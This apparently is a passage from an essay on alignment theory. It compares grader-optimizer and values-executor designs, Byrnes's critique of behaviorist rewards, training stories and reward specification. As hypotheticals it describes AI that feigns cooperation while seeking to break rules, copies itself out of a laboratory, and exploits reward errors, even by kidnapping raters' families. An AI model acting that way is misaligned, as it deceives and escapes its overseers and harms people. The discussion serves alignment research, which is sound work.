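|---|---|---|---|
| Getting the intended way of thinking into the agent | Grader-optimizer | Very, very hard | Hard |
| | Values-executor | Moderate to hard | Hard |
| Getting good results once it thinks that way | Grader-optimizer | Extremely hard | Very hard |
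| | Values-executor | Hard | Hard |

According to this summary, both men think a successfully trained values-executor is easier to get good results from. Turner attributed most of their disagreement to the first step, where he thinks values-executors are easier to produce and Shah sees no difference. Turner's case is also weakest there, because he has no method for predicting which values a series of rewards will create. Both men's ratings are impressions unsupported by measurements.

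### How much error each design tolerates

Turner also prefers values-executors because he thinks values can be imperfect and still work, whereas a grader that badly overrates even one plan will almost always ruin a grader-optimizer that searches well enough. If a strange impulse took over all of a person's decisions whenever they saw one particular QR code, their life would probably turn out much the same, because they would rarely see it.

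An agent that knows about such a flaw can also avoid what triggers it. Turner describes a man who is kind to his wife everywhere except in one vacation home, where he becomes abusive. If he knows this and isn't already there, he can stay away and try to fix the problem. This depends on the agent disliking its flaw, so a model that learned to value pictures of diamonds would have no reason to avoid them.

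Turner's examples also confine the flaw to rare situations, whereas Shah was worried about an agent that pursues the wrong object everywhere. Turner's account allows for such an agent, since he says a person who likes candy would probably start eating flowers if "flower" replaced "candy" in all the habits involved.

Turner also expects an AI with several strong values to act on all of them. If values work as he describes, an AI that cared about both people and paperclips would protect people and make paperclips. How far this helps depends on how the values trade off. Suppose an AI divides its resources between people and paperclips, giving people a weight of 0.4 and paperclips a weight of 0.6. If the benefit of each grows with the logarithm of the resources spent on it, the AI does best by its own standard when it spends 40 percent on people. If the benefit grows in direct proportion to the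 resources, it does best when it spends nothing on people.

Turner noted that Shah would be content with an AI that had Shah's present values, although nobody's present values are perfect. Shah agreed, because he expected a careful and powerful AI with those values to end up wanting roughly what he would want after long reflection. But this assumes that training has already given the AI a person's values, so it doesn't show that values slightly different from a person's would be safe.

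### Human values as evidence

Turner cites people as evidence that a robust score is unnecessary. People come to care about their friends, families and even dogs without trying to maximize the output of their brains' reward circuitry. That output would also be a terrible thing to maximize. Quintin Pope remarked that the person with the highest daily reward activation would not be Bill Gates or a genius physicist.

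Under the inner–outer division, human values count as inner alignment failures. Turner argues that anyone who insists on inner alignment rules out the only process known to have produced values that people endorse. He thinks this is about one bit of evidence, a factor of two, against the division. Someone who had considered inner alignment and its deliberate failure equally promising ways to give an AI good values would then give inner alignment a one-in-three chance.

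Even that modest shift may be too large. Turner points to billions of people, but they share one basic design, so they count as far fewer independent tests. People also judge their values by those same values, and any process that produces thinking creatures will probably produce creatures that approve of many of their own values. Humans show that values people endorse can arise without a robust score, but nobody chose those values in advance and then designed a reward to produce them, which is what AI developers need to do.

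Critics think the chisel view makes alignment harder because designers control reward functions far better than they control learned values. Turner agrees that this difference in control exists, but he replies that a network devoted to a particular objective would also need a precise internal structure, which nobody has described in detail or knows how to produce. If he is right, designers lose little control by dropping the inner–outer division, but they don't gain any.

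Turner also wrote that he would become more pessimistic about understanding how training shapes values if, within about a year, experiments had not confirmed an insight that depended on the chisel view. The best candidates among the experiments described here, inoculation prompting and the reward hacker trained on perfect labels, came about three years later.

### Rewards that respond to thoughts

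Another reading of the human case makes it less reassuring for AI developers. In *Reward Function Design* (2025), the alignment researcher Steven Byrnes calls a reward "behaviorist" if it depends only on visible actions or the state of the world. Almost every reward in the machine learning literature is behaviorist. Byrnes argues that such rewards will eventually produce AI that pretends to cooperate while looking for chances to break the rules, because a penalty for lying is in practice a penalty for getting caught. He is writing mainly about a future kind of brain-like AI, but he extends the argument to language models whose abilities come overwhelmingly from reinforcement learning.

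Byrnes thinks human social rewards work differently. Most people would refuse to let a supernatural being destroy a distant planet of happy aliens in exchange for a small bubble tea for their spouse, even if nobody would ever know. Byrnes's explanation is that merely thinking about the victims feels bad. On his account, the brain learns a detector for other people from faces, voices and touch. It stops updating the detector when nobody is present, but the detector still responds to thoughts about others, so people don't learn to stop caring about those who are absent.

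If Byrnes is right, the human case doesn't show that rewards for behavior alone will produce compassion. Turner could still say that the human reward system isn't robust, but that system would use information that an ordinary test suite or rater lacks. In a companion post, *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, Byrnes admits that his theory of the brain still needs much more experimental support. He doesn't claim to know the right reward function for a powerful AI, or even claim that one exists.

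Turner and Byrnes also draw different lessons from people who turn down things their brains would reward. Byrnes gives the example of someone who avoids a drug because they don't want to become addicted. Some addicts take medicine that stops a drug from feeling good, which amounts to editing their own reward function. This seems sensible to the person doing it, but a programmer who had written that reward function would have lost control of the agent.

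Byrnes keeps the words "outer" and "inner" for behaviorist rewards. Outer misalignment means that the reward favors behavior the programmer didn't want. Inner misalignment means that the agent's learned estimate of what is good differs from the reward in unfamiliar situations. If the agent acts on a bad estimate by copying itself out of a laboratory, correcting the estimate afterward is too late. Byrnes thinks the distinction becomes much less useful when rewards respond to thoughts, since the reward then depends on motives as well as results.

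Byrnes doesn't think dropping the inner–outer division removes the danger of scoring errors. An agent whose motives come to fit its reward too closely will exploit the reward's mistakes, for example by kidnapping its raters' families to get positive feedback. Developers could stop updating its motives before the fit became so close, but its values would then depend heavily on its early experiences. Byrnes considers stopping all updates at the same time too crude, but he has no complete alternative.

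### New ways to divide the problem

Hubinger acknowledged that he had been wrong to start from an aligned loss, but the problem can still be divided. He also proposed "training stories", which have two parts. The training goal describes the model developers hope to get, including how it works inside. The training rationale explains why training would produce that model and not another. This closely matches the distinction between how an agent thinks and how training shapes it. The inner–outer division is then a special case in which the training goal is a model that optimizes the loss it is trained on.

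Developers who choose a different training goal no longer need a loss that would be safe to maximize, but they still need a rationale that rules out other models. If they want an AI that seeks gold coins, they have to explain why their rewards won't produce one that seeks any metal disk. Training stories therefore support the weak form of the fifth premise, because developers have to account for scoring errors that training reinforces. They don't support the demand that a scorer withstand every possible input.

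A different proposal, credited to John Wentworth, keeps more of the inner–outer division. The first part, reward specification, is to find a function J that scores whole policies, such that any policy with a nearly optimal score is desirable. The second part, adequate policy learning, is to find a policy with a nearly optimal score. That policy doesn't have to contain a mesa-optimizer that pursues J. For example, an uploaded copy of an ethical person would have many other goals and might still be safe. Pursuing J isn't enough for safety either, since a model that actually pursued it could kill everyone through incompetence.

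J has to cover everything a policy might do, including in situations that training never samples. A high score can then guarantee that a catastrophe is unlikely. Suppose J gives each possible course of events a score between 0 and 1, with 0 for a catastrophe, and averages these scores over everything the policy might encounter. A policy that averages at least 0.999 has at most a 0.1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. An average over training situations alone would not guarantee this in new situations.

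One reader thought it extremely likely that some policies could do harm and still get a good score from J. The proposal's author agreed that this was true of most choices of J, but called it a failure of reward specification. Under this division the scorer must be robust by definition, so the strong version of the reply to Turner holds for anyone who adopts the division. The proposal's author hopes to achieve this robustness with a formal model of the world and mathematical proofs about the policy, and expects even computing J to be extremely hard.

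The model of the world would also contain errors. The author suggests that if its probabilities are within 1 percent of the real ones, those errors should add at most about 1 percent to the chance of failure. That is true if the 1 percent covers the policy's whole future, but errors at each step can accumulate. An error of 0.01 percent per step could add up to as much as 63 percent over 10,000 steps.

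An older argument over definitions shows how a division would have to change to avoid this demand. Suppose a robot trains in a world without lava, under a reward function that would give it 100 points for stepping in lava. If outer alignment covers only training situations, and inner alignment means doing well by that reward, then both the reward and a robot that walks into lava after deployment count as aligned. One solution is to require the reward to be right everywhere, as reward specification does. Another is to require good behavior from the trained robot in deployment, and to treat the reward only as a means to that end. The second solution places fewer requirements on the reward, but developers then have to show that the robot will avoid lava it has never seen.

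Turner prefers to reason about how training shapes behavior rather than search for a goal that is safe to maximize over every possible future. He compares that search to examining every physically possible version of tonight's hike to find out where one might trip. But he accepts the simpler approach of rewarding wins and letting training work out the rest in chess, where the program sees the whole board and the rules determine who has won.
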